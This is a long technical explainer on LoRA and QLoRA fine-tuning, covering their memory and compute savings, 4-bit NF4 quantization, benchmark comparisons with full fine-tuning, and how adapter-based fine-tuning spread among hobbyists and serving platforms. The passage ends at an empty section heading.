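# LoRA and QLoRA: low-rank adaptation and the spread of cheap fine-tuning

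## Why fine-tuning was expensive, and how LoRA makes it cheaper

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a large neural network for a new task without changing its original weights. It trains only a pair of small matrices added beside each chosen weight matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced the method at Microsoft in *LoRA* (2021) and tested it on models as large as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights. QLoRA, a 2023 extension, also compresses the fixed weights to 4 bits each.

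LoRA and QLoRA are methods of fine-tuning. Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset so that it does a particular job well. In full fine-tuning, every weight of the model may change. A cheaper option is to leave the weights unchanged and put a few worked examples in the model's input, but in 2021 this was often much worse. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-3 on MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and guessing scores about 33%. GPT-3 scored 40.6% with examples in its input and 89.5% after full fine-tuning.

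### What training has to store

A network's weights are the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Most of them are stored in large tables called weight matrices. A layer takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W, and passes on the result Wx. To run the model, a graphics processor (GPU) has to hold the weights in memory. Everything else it must hold adds 20% or less, according to *Transformer Math*, a 2023 guide from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, GPT-3's weights take up 350 GB.

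Training a model takes more memory than running it. After each batch of examples, the software compares the model's predictions with the right answers and works backwards through the network to compute a gradient, which gives the rate at which the error would change if each weight moved slightly. An optimizer then uses the gradients to update the weights. The usual optimizer is Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014), which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients (the momentum) and one of their squares (the variance). It moves the weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second, times a chosen step size, the learning rate. As a result, a weight moves steadily if its gradients keep the same sign but hardly moves if they jump between positive and negative.

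Kingma and Ba listed small memory requirements among Adam's merits. Two extra numbers per weight is indeed a small requirement until the weights run into the billions. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, worked out the bill for GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, under the standard practice of doing most arithmetic in 16 bits but keeping the optimizer's numbers in 32:

| What the GPU holds | Bytes per weight | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
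|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 3 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 3 GB |
| Second copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 6 GB |
| Adam's momentum, 32-bit | 4 | 6 GB |
| Adam's variance, 32-bit | 4 | 6 GB |
| Total | 16 | 24 GB |

Training keeps a second, higher-precision copy of the weights because a single update is often too small to register in a 16-bit number. In total, a model that takes up 3 GB when it runs needs at least 24 GB to train. Half of that memory holds the gradients and both copies of the weights, and the other half holds Adam's averages.

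Training takes more than 24 GB because the backward pass also needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, known as activations. For GPT-2, with batches of 32 texts of about a thousand tokens (word fragments) each, Rajbhandari and colleagues put these at about 60 GB. Recomputing most of them when needed reduces that to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation. Together, these memory requirements explain why GPT-2, whose weights take up only 3 GB, can't be trained on a 32 GB GPU.

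These calculations are still current. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same 16 bytes per weight, and *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) describes AdamW, a slight modification of Adam, as still the default in mainstream large-model training. There are exceptions among the largest models. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, used a newer optimizer called Muon, though most open models are still trained with Adam.

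Full fine-tuning also produces a complete new model for every task, each as large as the original. A company that fine-tunes GPT-3 for a hundred customers has to store a hundred 350 GB models, or 35 TB in total, and load a different 350 GB whenever it switches customers.

### Adapter layers and prefix tuning

Before LoRA, researchers had reduced the storage problem by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted new layers, called adapters, into the network. Each adapter reduces its input from d numbers to a much smaller m, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to the original input. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, Google's BERT model scored 80.0 with adapters and 80.4 with full fine-tuning. The adapters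 added 3.6% to the parameter count per task, so covering all nine tasks took 1.3 times the parameters of one BERT, compared with nine times for full fine-tuning.

That is a good result, but adapter layers slow the model down when it is used. They add depth, and a GPU has to finish one layer before it starts the next, however small the layer is. Hu and colleagues timed the effect on a medium-sized GPT-2. For one short text at a time, the original adapter design raised the time for a forward pass from 19.8 to 25.8 milliseconds, an increase of 30%. With 32 longer texts at once and smaller adapter layers, the increase was 3%. The delay therefore matters most in a live service that answers one request at a time.

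*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) left the network's layers unchanged and put a short run of "virtual tokens" in front of the text. These tokens are lists of numbers, one set for each layer, that training adjusts freely without having to match real words. With 0.1% as many trained parameters as full fine-tuning, prefix tuning matched it at turning data tables into sentences but scored lower at summarizing news articles (35.05 against 37.25 on a measure of overlap with human summaries).

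A model can process only so many tokens at once, so the virtual tokens leave less room for the task's input. Adding more of them did not reliably improve accuracy. When Hu and colleagues tried a simpler variant on GPT-3, accuracy at writing database queries rose to 63.1% with 256 prefix tokens but fell to 55.9% with 512.

### The low-rank guess

The best evidence at the time that training a small number of parameters could be enough came from Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They froze a pretrained model and let training adjust only d numbers, which a fixed random projection spread over all the model's weights. They then measured each task's intrinsic dimension, the smallest d that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning (if full fine-tuning gets 85% right, the target is 76.5%). For RoBERTa-Large,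 a model with 355 million weights, it was 207 on a paraphrase test with about 3,700 training examples, and 774 on a similar test with about 363,000. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers than smaller ones.

This inspired Hu and colleagues to hypothesize that ΔW, the total change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix, has a low "intrinsic rank". The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can vary. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix can have a rank of up to 12,288, but they guessed that the useful part of ΔW needs only a few independent directions.

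The intrinsic-dimension experiments showed that fine-tuning has far fewer effective degrees of freedom than the model has weights, which made a low-rank version worth trying. They did not show that the change in the weights is low-rank. A few trained numbers spread at random across a matrix generally produce a full-rank change, and the experiments measured only how many were needed to reach 90% of the full fine-tuning score.

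### How LoRA works

Take a frozen weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA puts two new matrices beside it: A, with r rows and k columns, and B, with d rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, and whoever runs the training picks it, usually far below d and k. The layer's output h for an input x becomes

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

The first term is the layer's original output. In the second, A condenses the input to r numbers and B expands them to the full output size, so the correction can vary in at most r independent directions. The constant α scales the correction. Dividing by r lets a user change the rank without searching for a new learning rate. Hu and colleagues set α equal to the first rank they tried and did not change it.

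LoRA initializes A with random values and B with zeros. Their product BA is then zero, so training starts from exactly the pretrained model. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for B depends on Ax and the gradient for A depends on B. With A random and B zero, the first step changes only B, and later steps can change both.

During training, the software computes gradients and keeps Adam's averages for A and B. It uses W₀ in the computation but never changes it, so W₀ needs no stored gradient, averages or second 32-bit copy.

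When training is over, the user can compute W = W₀ + (α/r)BA once and store it in place of W₀. The merged matrix has the same shape as the original, so the model runs at its original speed. Adapter layers cannot be merged this way, because they sit after the existing layer instead of beside it and contain a nonlinear function, which no single matrix can reproduce. To switch tasks, the user subtracts one task's (α/r)BA from W and adds another's. A merged model does only one task at a time, so answering requests for different tasks in the same batch means leaving the matrices unmerged and doing a little extra computation.

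### The GPT-3 numbers

The attention part of each GPT-3 layer, which relates each token to the others, has four matrices of 12,288 by 12,288, each with about 151 million weights. A rank-4 LoRA adapter for one of them consists of two matrices of 12,288 by 4, with 2 × 12,288 × 4 = 98,304 weights in total, or 1,536 times fewer.

Hu and colleagues adapted the query and value matrices, two of the four attention matrices in each of the model's 96 layers. The resulting 192 adapters contain about 18.9 million trained numbers, roughly a ten-thousandth of the model's 175 billion. This overall reduction is larger than the 1,536-fold reduction for each adapted matrix because those matrices hold only about a sixth of the model's weights, and the rest get no adapter.

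LoRA shrank the file saved after fine-tuning GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB. Storing a hundred adapted versions therefore takes about 354 GB, including one copy of the base model, instead of 35 TB.

Memory during training fell by much less, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The 1.2 TB is well below the 2.8 TB that 16 bytes per weight would give for GPT-3, so the two figures were calculated differently and shouldn't be combined. The remaining 350 GB is the size of the frozen weights at two bytes each, which LoRA does not reduce. Storing them still takes eleven 32 GB GPUs, which is why QLoRA later reduced the memory needed to store the frozen weights.

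### Why computation falls by only a third

The saving in arithmetic is even smaller. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, derives it for an N-by-N matrix W by counting multiply-adds, each of which is one multiplication and one addition.

Full fine-tuning does three things with the matrix for each token:

1. It computes the output Wx on the way forward, which takes N² multiply-adds.
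2. On the way back, it multiplies the gradient at the output by the transpose of W to get the gradient at the input, so that earlier layers can compute theirs. This takes another N².
3. It computes the gradient for W itself, which takes N² more.

The total is 3N². LoRA leaves out the third step, because W does not change. It still has to do the first two, and it does all three for A and for B. Each of those has N × R entries, where R is the rank, so together they cost 6NR. The total for LoRA is

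2N² + 6NR

This divided by 3N² is 2/3 + 2R/N. When N = 12,288, the second term is less than 0.001 at rank R = 4 and about 0.01 at R = 64.

So whatever the rank, LoRA needs at least two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning. A frozen weight needs no gradient or optimizer state, and it doesn't have to be saved again for each task. But every token still passes through it on the forward pass, and the error signal still passes through it on the backward pass. The ten-thousandfold reduction applies to the number of trained parameters and the size of the file that holds them, not to the computation in a training run.

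The measured speeds fit the formula reasonably well. Full fine-tuning of GPT-3 processed 32.5 tokens per second on each GPU, and LoRA processed 43.1, which is about 25% less time per token. The formula gives 33%, but it counts only the work on weight matrices and omits attention's comparisons between tokens and the time GPUs spend exchanging data.

### The results of 2021

LoRA's savings would matter little if the adapted models were worse. Hu and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-3 using three tasks: WikiSQL (turning questions into database queries), MNLI, and SAMSum (summarizing chat conversations). WikiSQL and MNLI scores are the percentage of correct answers. SAMSum is scored with ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, which measure overlap with a human-written summary.

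| Method | Trained parameters | WikiSQL | MNLI | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175,256 million | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 / 28.0 / 44.5 |
| Prefix tuning (all layers) | 20.2 million | 70.1 | 89.5 | 50.8 / 27.3 / 43.5 |
| Adapter layers | 40.1 million | 73.2 | 91.5 | 53.2 / 29.0 / 45.1 |
| LoRA, smaller | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 / 29.8 / 45.9 |
| LoRA, larger | 37.7 million | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 / 29.2 / 45.1 |

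WikiSQL scores varied by about half a point from run to run, so full fine-tuning and both versions of LoRA are effectively tied on that task. On MNLI, where scores varied by about a tenth of a point, LoRA scored two points higher than full fine-tuning.

LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning is somewhat suspect. Full fine-tuning can reach any set of weights that LoRA can, so LoRA can't be winning because it is more expressive. Adapter layers also beat full fine-tuning on MNLI by nearly as much. More likely, the full fine-tuning runs were not as good as they could have been, or training fewer parameters guards against overfitting. It is safer to conclude that LoRA did no worse than full fine-tuning on these tasks. The same was true of smaller models on GLUE, where LoRA averaged 89.0 against 88.9 for full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-Large, and 91.3 against 91.1 on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa XXL.

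"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" reports training GPT-3 with adapters on the query and value matrices at ranks from 1 to 64. The researchers were surprised by how little the rank mattered. Accuracy at ranks 1 and 64 was 73.4% and 73.5% on WikiSQL, and 91.3% and 91.4% on MNLI. The most important direction in the trained matrices was largely the same at ranks 8 and 64, while the others mostly differed, which suggests that much of what the higher ranks added was noise.

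Rank 1 was not always enough in the LoRA paper's experiments. With adapters on the query matrices alone, WikiSQL accuracy was 68.8% at rank 1 and 70.5% at rank 4, and no rank tested matched the accuracy of adapting both the query and value matrices. GPT-2 also did somewhat better at rank 4 than at rank 1 when writing restaurant descriptions from data.

Hu and colleagues warned that a small rank may not suffice for every task or dataset. If a task were in a different language from the one the model saw in pretraining, they wrote, retraining the whole model could certainly beat LoRA at a small rank. Tests on WikiSQL and MNLI could not have shown where a small rank stops being enough, because both datasets are in English and require only short answers in a fixed format from a model that already handles English well. Later tests found such a limit on datasets too large for the adapter to absorb.

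## How QLoRA trains on a 4-bit model, and how close LoRA comes to full fine-tuning

Even with LoRA, the frozen weights have to fit in GPU memory. For a 65-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight, they take 130 GB, enough to fill nearly three 48 GB GPUs. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues showed in *QLoRA* (2023) that the frozen weights can be stored in 4 bits each while ordinary 16-bit LoRA adapters train on top of them.

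### Rounding weights to 16 levels

Quantization means storing numbers with fewer bits by rounding each to one of a few allowed levels. Four bits can distinguish 16 levels. QLoRA's set, 4-bit NormalFloat or NF4, consists of these (to three decimals):

−1, −0.696, −0.525, −0.395, −0.284, −0.185, −0.091, 0, 0.080, 0.161, 0.246, 0.338, 0.441, 0.563, 0.723, 1

The software splits each weight matrix into blocks of 64 weights. It divides every weight in a block by the block's largest absolute value, so that all 64 lie between −1 and 1, and then stores the position of the nearest level in the list, a number from 0 to 15. It also keeps the largest absolute value as the block's scaling constant, so that it can undo the division later. Here are five weights from a block whose largest absolute value is 0.08:

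| Original weight | Divided by 0.08 | Nearest level | Stored number | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.080 | −1.000 | −1 | 0 | −0.0800 |
| −0.012 | −0.150 | −0.185 | 5 | −0.0148 |
| 0.002 | 0.025 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.030 | 0.375 | 0.338 | 11 | 0.0270 |
| 0.050 | 0.625 | 0.563 | 13 | 0.0450 |

Small blocks limit the rounding error caused by unusually large weights. If a whole matrix used one constant, a single huge weight would cause all the others to be scaled close to zero and rounded to the same two or three levels. With blocks of 64, it affects only the 63 other weights in its block.

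### Why the levels are unevenly spaced

Trained weights mostly follow a bell curve centered on zero. In a block of 64 such weights, the largest is typically about 2.5 standard deviations from zero, so about two thirds of the weights fall between −0.4 and 0.4 after scaling. NF4 has nine levels in that range, while 16 evenly spaced levels would include only six. In exchange, NF4 rounds the few large weights more coarsely, because neighboring levels are about 0.3 apart at the ends, compared with about 0.08 near zero.

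Dettmers and colleagues based the levels on quantiles of the normal distribution, the points that cut a bell curve into slices of equal probability, so each level should receive about the same number of weights. They built the negative and positive halves separately to make zero one of the levels, then rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. Across a range of language models, mean perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 27.41 with NF4, 29.48 with the better of two 4-bit floating-point formats, and 34.34 with evenly spaced 4-bit integers.

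NF4 is not quite "information theoretically optimal" for normally distributed weights, although the QLoRA paper calls it that. Yoshida (2023), in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)*, pointed out that the distribution of the scaled weights depends on the block size, so no single set of levels can be optimal for all sizes. NF4 doesn't use its levels equally often, and sets of levels that do gave worse language models. *Improving Block-Wise LLM Quantization by 4-bit Block-Wise Optimal Float (BOF4)* (2025) argues that equal use is the wrong target because it doesn't minimize the rounding error unless the data are spread uniformly. The case for NF4 therefore rests on its measured results.

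### Double quantization and paged optimizers

The scaling constants take up memory too. One 32-bit constant for every 64 weights adds 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight, an eighth on top of the 4 bits. Double quantization compresses the constants in the same way as the weights. The software subtracts their mean (they are all positive), groups them into blocks of 256, and stores each in 8 bits, with one 32-bit constant per group. The overhead becomes

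8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight

This saves 0.373 bits per weight, or about 3 GB for 65 billion weights. The saving is small, but it can be enough to make a model fit on a particular GPU.

Paged optimizers handle the brief spikes in memory use that occur when a batch contains long texts. When the GPU runs out of room, the software moves Adam's running averages to the computer's ordinary memory and brings them back for the next update. Dettmers and colleagues found that this did not slow training for a 65-billion-parameter model with a batch size of 16, but they did not measure when paging would start to slow it.

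### Training through the 4-bit weights

QLoRA stores weights in 4 bits but does its arithmetic in 16. Each time a layer runs, the software restores the constants, uses them to expand the 4-bit weights to 16 bits, multiplies the input by the expanded weights, and adds the adapter's output. It expands the weights again on the backward pass so that the error signal can reach the adapters in earlier layers. Training changes only the adapters, so the coarse rounding doesn't stop it, even though a typical update would be far too small to move a 4-bit weight from one of its 16 levels to the next.

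The repeated expansion costs extra computation, as *FourTune* (2026) notes, so QLoRA saves memory at some expense in speed compared with 16-bit LoRA.

Full fine-tuning of LLaMA 65B, the largest of the language models Meta released in early 2023, takes more than 780 GB of memory, and QLoRA reduces this to less than 48 GB. The 780 GB figure assumes 12 bytes per weight, without the extra 32-bit copy of the weights that many training set-ups keep. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Dettmers and colleagues report in slides on the method that LoRA reduces memory from 840 GB to 154 GB, and 4-bit storage reduces it further to about 46 GB.

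### What QLoRA matched

To test whether 4-bit storage makes the fine-tuned model worse, Dettmers and colleagues trained LLaMA models of four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, on two sets of instructions with answers. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Mean accuracy was 53.1% for QLoRA with NF4, 53.0% for 16-bit LoRA, and 52.2% with an ordinary 4-bit floating-point format. Individual pairs of NF4 and 16-bit runs differed by up to 1.4 points in either direction, so their averages are effectively equal.

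The baseline in this test was LoRA. Dettmers and colleagues compared QLoRA with full fine-tuning only on smaller models. On T5, a Google model, QLoRA did slightly better at 3 billion parameters (55.3 against 54.3 on a measure of overlap with reference answers) and slightly worse at 11 billion (60.9 against 62.0). They could not afford full fine-tuning at 33 and 65 billion parameters, and they acknowledged that they had not shown that QLoRA matches it at those sizes. The abstract nevertheless describes fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model "while preserving full 16-bit finetuning task performance", a stronger claim than the experiments support.

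Later work supports the narrower result. Over repeated runs in *AQLoRA* (2026), QLoRA averaged 74.69 and 16-bit LoRA 74.80. But a QLoRA adapter is harder to merge into its base model than an ordinary LoRA adapter. In *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (2026), the small model Qwen3-0.6B scored 57.2, 83.5 and 66.7 on three tasks with QLoRA, close to its scores after 16-bit fine-tuning. When the adapter was merged and the result rounded back to 4 bits, the scores fell to 0.0, 0.7 and 3.6, about the same as before training. Rounding probably erases most of the adapter's corrections because they are smaller than the gaps between 4-bit levels. Users can avoid this by keeping the adapter separate or merging it into a 16-bit copy.

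### Which layers to adapt, and the learning rate

QLoRA's results also depended on a change to LoRA. Hu and colleagues had put adapters only on attention matrices. Dettmers and colleagues matched full fine-tuning on LLaMA 7B only when they put adapters on every linear layer. The extra adapters used little memory. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a typical set took 26 MB, compared with about 5,000 MB for the 4-bit base model.

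Most of the benefit of adapting more layers comes from the MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a model's weights. Biderman, Portes and colleagues found this when training on code, in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). Thinking Machines Lab showed that the benefit doesn't come simply from training more parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, MLP adapters at rank 128 beat attention adapters at rank 256, although both had about 250 million parameters.

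LoRA also needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab tested 14 models and found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times higher, but found no theory that explains this ratio. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) reports a ratio of about 33, with a best LoRA rate of 0.001 for every model size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The disagreement matters less than it seems because the loss changes slowly around the best rate. In that study, using 0.001 everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning the rate for each case (a nat is the unit of loss, and 0.01 nats is a change of about 1% in the average probability a model gives each correct token).

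A poor choice of learning rate can still decide a comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning, so if a study tunes one method more carefully than the other, its result partly reflects the difference in tuning. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained two 400-million-parameter models to label prompts as safe or unsafe. When the models trained on labels alone, at learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by two to three percentage points. They then used the same search to choose both methods' learning rates on one of the models, and the gap closed.

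### How much an adapter can learn

The 2021 tests on GPT-3 used fairly easy tasks. Biderman and colleagues tried harder ones, training Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. They used either question-and-answer sets of roughly 100 million tokens or up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary code and web text, and they searched for the best learning rate for each method. The table gives the best percentage of problems solved, on HumanEval for code and GSM8K for grade-school math:

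| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, questions and answers | 49.7 | 49.8 |
| Math, questions and answers | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| Code, 20 billion tokens | 26.3 | 22.4 |
| Math, up to 20 billion tokens | 29.3 | 20.3 |

At high rank, LoRA kept up with full fine-tuning on the question-and-answer datasets but fell well behind on the large ones. After 20 billion tokens of code, it performed about as well as full fine-tuning did after 4 billion. Lower ranks did worse. On the code questions, rank 16 scored 35.8 and rank 64 scored 41.7 after four passes through the data.

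Biderman and colleagues also examined how full fine-tuning on the large code dataset changed the weights. Capturing 90% of the variation in the change took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. So the guess that inspired LoRA, that fine-tuning makes a low-rank change, was wrong for this kind of training. But they pointed out that a low-rank change may still work equally well where full fine-tuning finds a high-rank one, and the results on the smaller datasets suggest that it often does.

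In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab tested where LoRA stops matching full fine-tuning. The lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction-following and reasoning data at ranks from 1 to 512, and tuned the learning rate separately for each condition. It measured loss instead of scoring answers because loss is less noisy. With adapters on all layers, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same loss curve on small and medium-sized datasets. Lower-rank adapters also followed this curve at first, but the lower the rank, the sooner they fell behind. An adapter that runs out of capacity keeps learning, but more slowly.

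A rough calculation shows why dataset size matters. Earlier work found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and each token of text carries at most about 1 bit that a model can't already predict. A rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama-2-7B has about 640 million parameters, so it can store roughly 1.3 billion bits. That is more than enough for 100 million tokens of questions and answers, but far too little for 20 billion tokens if the model had to memorize them all. This estimate fits the pattern in the table but is too crude to predict individual results. For example, a rank-64 adapter should have room for about 320 million bits, yet it still did badly on the code questions.

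### Reinforcement learning needs very little capacity

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, however long the attempt. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 math problems:

10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

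A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters, nearly ten times as many as there are bits to learn. LoRA matched full fine-tuning in these experiments, even at rank 1. It also did so in a larger test with Qwen3-8B on harder problems, where models trained with either method learned to backtrack and check their own work. The argument applies to policy-gradient methods like the one used here, but other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract more information from each attempt.

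Independent evidence supports parity. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier experiment in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning when training LLaMA-7B on human feedback. However, higher ranks can make results worse. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that LoRA performed steadily across low ranks but collapsed abruptly at high ones, and that larger batches did not fix it. Lack of capacity can't explain the collapse, since a higher rank only adds capacity.

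### The gap that remains

O'Neill and colleagues at the AI infrastructure company Baseten compared LoRA at rank 64 with full fine-tuning on customers' data. They trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models on 5,000 examples from each of four real tasks, at two batch sizes. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement that full fine-tuning made over the untuned model.

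The conflict with Thinking Machines Lab's finding of equal performance is smaller than the score of 72 to 0 makes it seem. At O'Neill and colleagues' recommended settings, the average gap was 0.008 nats for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.003 nats for the 32-billion-parameter one, which is a difference of about 0.8% and 0.3% in the probability given to each correct token. Learning curves that close together look the same on a plot. But a result this consistent is unlikely to be chance, so full fine-tuning probably has a real but very small advantage even on small datasets.

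Capacity probably isn't the reason, because raising the rank from 64 to 128 lowered the loss by less than 0.001 nats at best. Batch size may be part of it. Thinking Machines Lab found that larger batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever the rank, and suspects this is because a product of two matrices is harder to optimize than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, where the gap was smaller.

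### Does LoRA forget less?

Fine-tuning on one subject can damage a model's other abilities. Biderman and colleagues measured this with three tests of common sense and elementary science. After training on code questions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on these tests and the rank-64 LoRA model averaged 50.9%. Part of the gap arose because the rank-64 model also learned less about code, but the rank-256 LoRA model learned as much as the fully fine-tuned one and still forgot less. After training on math, the LoRA and fully fine-tuned models had forgotten about the same amount.

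Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the cause in the weights. They broke each matrix into singular vectors, the directions along which it acts, ranked by strength. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing directions. LoRA often added strong new ones that resembled none of the originals, which they named intruder dimensions. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on math with LoRA, they reduced the strongest intruder in every matrix to 30% of its strength. This reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the math test by only 0.1%, which is good evidence that the intruders cause forgetting and contribute little to the new skill.

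LoRA still usually forgot less than full fine-tuning in their experiments, even when both had learned the new task equally well. But at high learning rates, LoRA created many intruders and forgot more. It also forgot more when they trained a model on six tasks in a row and merged the adapter after each, because the intruders accumulated. Keeping a separate adapter for each task avoids that problem.

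Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, challenged the idea that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. They compared the two methods across a range of learning rates, using models saved at several points during training. On a small GPT-2 model, when fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining, for every LoRA version there was a fully fine-tuned version that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning also did better on Llama-2-7B.

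Liu and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Biderman and colleagues, who compared each method only at the learning rate that produced the most learning. When Liu and colleagues did the same, they also found that LoRA forgot less. But full fine-tuning at a lower rate changes the weights less and so also forgets less, which means that limiting forgetting doesn't require a low-rank adapter. The disagreement isn't fully settled for larger models, because Liu and colleagues' experiment on Llama-2-7B used only math data. Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning slightly better at balancing learning against forgetting on math, and LoRA's clearest advantage had been on code.

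## How cheap fine-tuning spread, and what the "No Moat" memo got right and wrong

LoRA reached hobbyists first through image generators, then through chatbots. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, was a capable image generator that anyone could download, and its weight matrices take LoRA adapters just as a language model's do. A user could train an adapter on a handful of pictures to make the model draw a particular character, object or style. Such tasks need very little capacity. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) trained a newer image generator to draw 28 specific objects. Adapters of rank 4 and rank 32 reproduced them about equally well, scoring roughly 73 out of 100 for similarity.

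Language models had no real equivalent until March 2023. Meta announced LLaMA in late February but published only the code. The weights leaked within about a week, on 3 March according to the timeline in a Google memo that Patel and Ahmad published in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023). On 13 March, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Eric Wang, a programmer, published Alpaca-LoRA, which did the same training with LoRA "within hours on a single RTX 4090", a gaming graphics card. Because an adapter contains none of Meta's weights, people could share it separately. The memo's author thought this freed adapters from Meta's license, which barred commercial use.

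Shared software then removed most of the programming from fine-tuning. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and tools for using them, maintains the PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning) library. In the company's guide to repeating Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, one line of code sets up an adapter with three settings: the rank, α and the layers to adapt. When Dettmers and colleagues released QLoRA, they built it into Hugging Face's software and published 32 adapters, covering four sizes of LLaMA and eight datasets. Anyone with a suitable GPU could reuse those adapters or train new ones without writing the 4-bit arithmetic.

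### One base model, many adapters

Small adapters also make customized models cheaper to run. A company offering 50 fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B would need about 800 GB of GPU memory to hold 50 full copies at 16 bits. With LoRA at rank 32 on all layers, each version adds about 88 million numbers, or 175 MB, so one base model and 50 adapters fit in about 25 GB, not counting the memory for users' conversations.

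The server can answer requests for different versions in the same batch. It multiplies all the inputs by the frozen matrix W₀ together, then adds to each result the correction from that customer's adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, the correction takes 1/64 as many multiply-adds as the shared step. Thinking Machines Lab notes that widely used serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang work this way. In *Efficiently serve dozens of fine-tuned models with vLLM on Amazon SageMaker AI* (2026), Robinson, Saupe and colleagues at Amazon extended the technique to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They wanted dozens of custom models, each with too few users to keep a GPU busy, to share one so that customers wouldn't pay for idle hardware.

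Thinking Machines applied the same idea to training with Tinker, a service it launched in October 2025 and opened to all customers that December. A customer writes a simple Python script that sets the data and the training method, and Tinker spreads the work over many GPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In full fine-tuning, every customer's weights would differ after the first update, so each run would need its own copy of the model. With LoRA, the frozen weights stay the same for everyone. SiliconANGLE reported at the launch that this lets teams share them and cuts costs.

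Thinking Machines therefore had a commercial reason to find that LoRA works as well as full fine-tuning, and published that finding only days before the launch. But its *LoRA Primer* warns customers that LoRA does worse on large datasets, and suggests choosing an adapter with at least as many parameters as there are tokens in the training answers. By that rule, the rank-32 adapter above can handle up to about 88 million tokens. Hugging Face's guide also reproduces one of the reinforcement learning results, with a rank-1 adapter matching full fine-tuning on a different 3-billion-parameter model.

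### Do the variants of LoRA differ?

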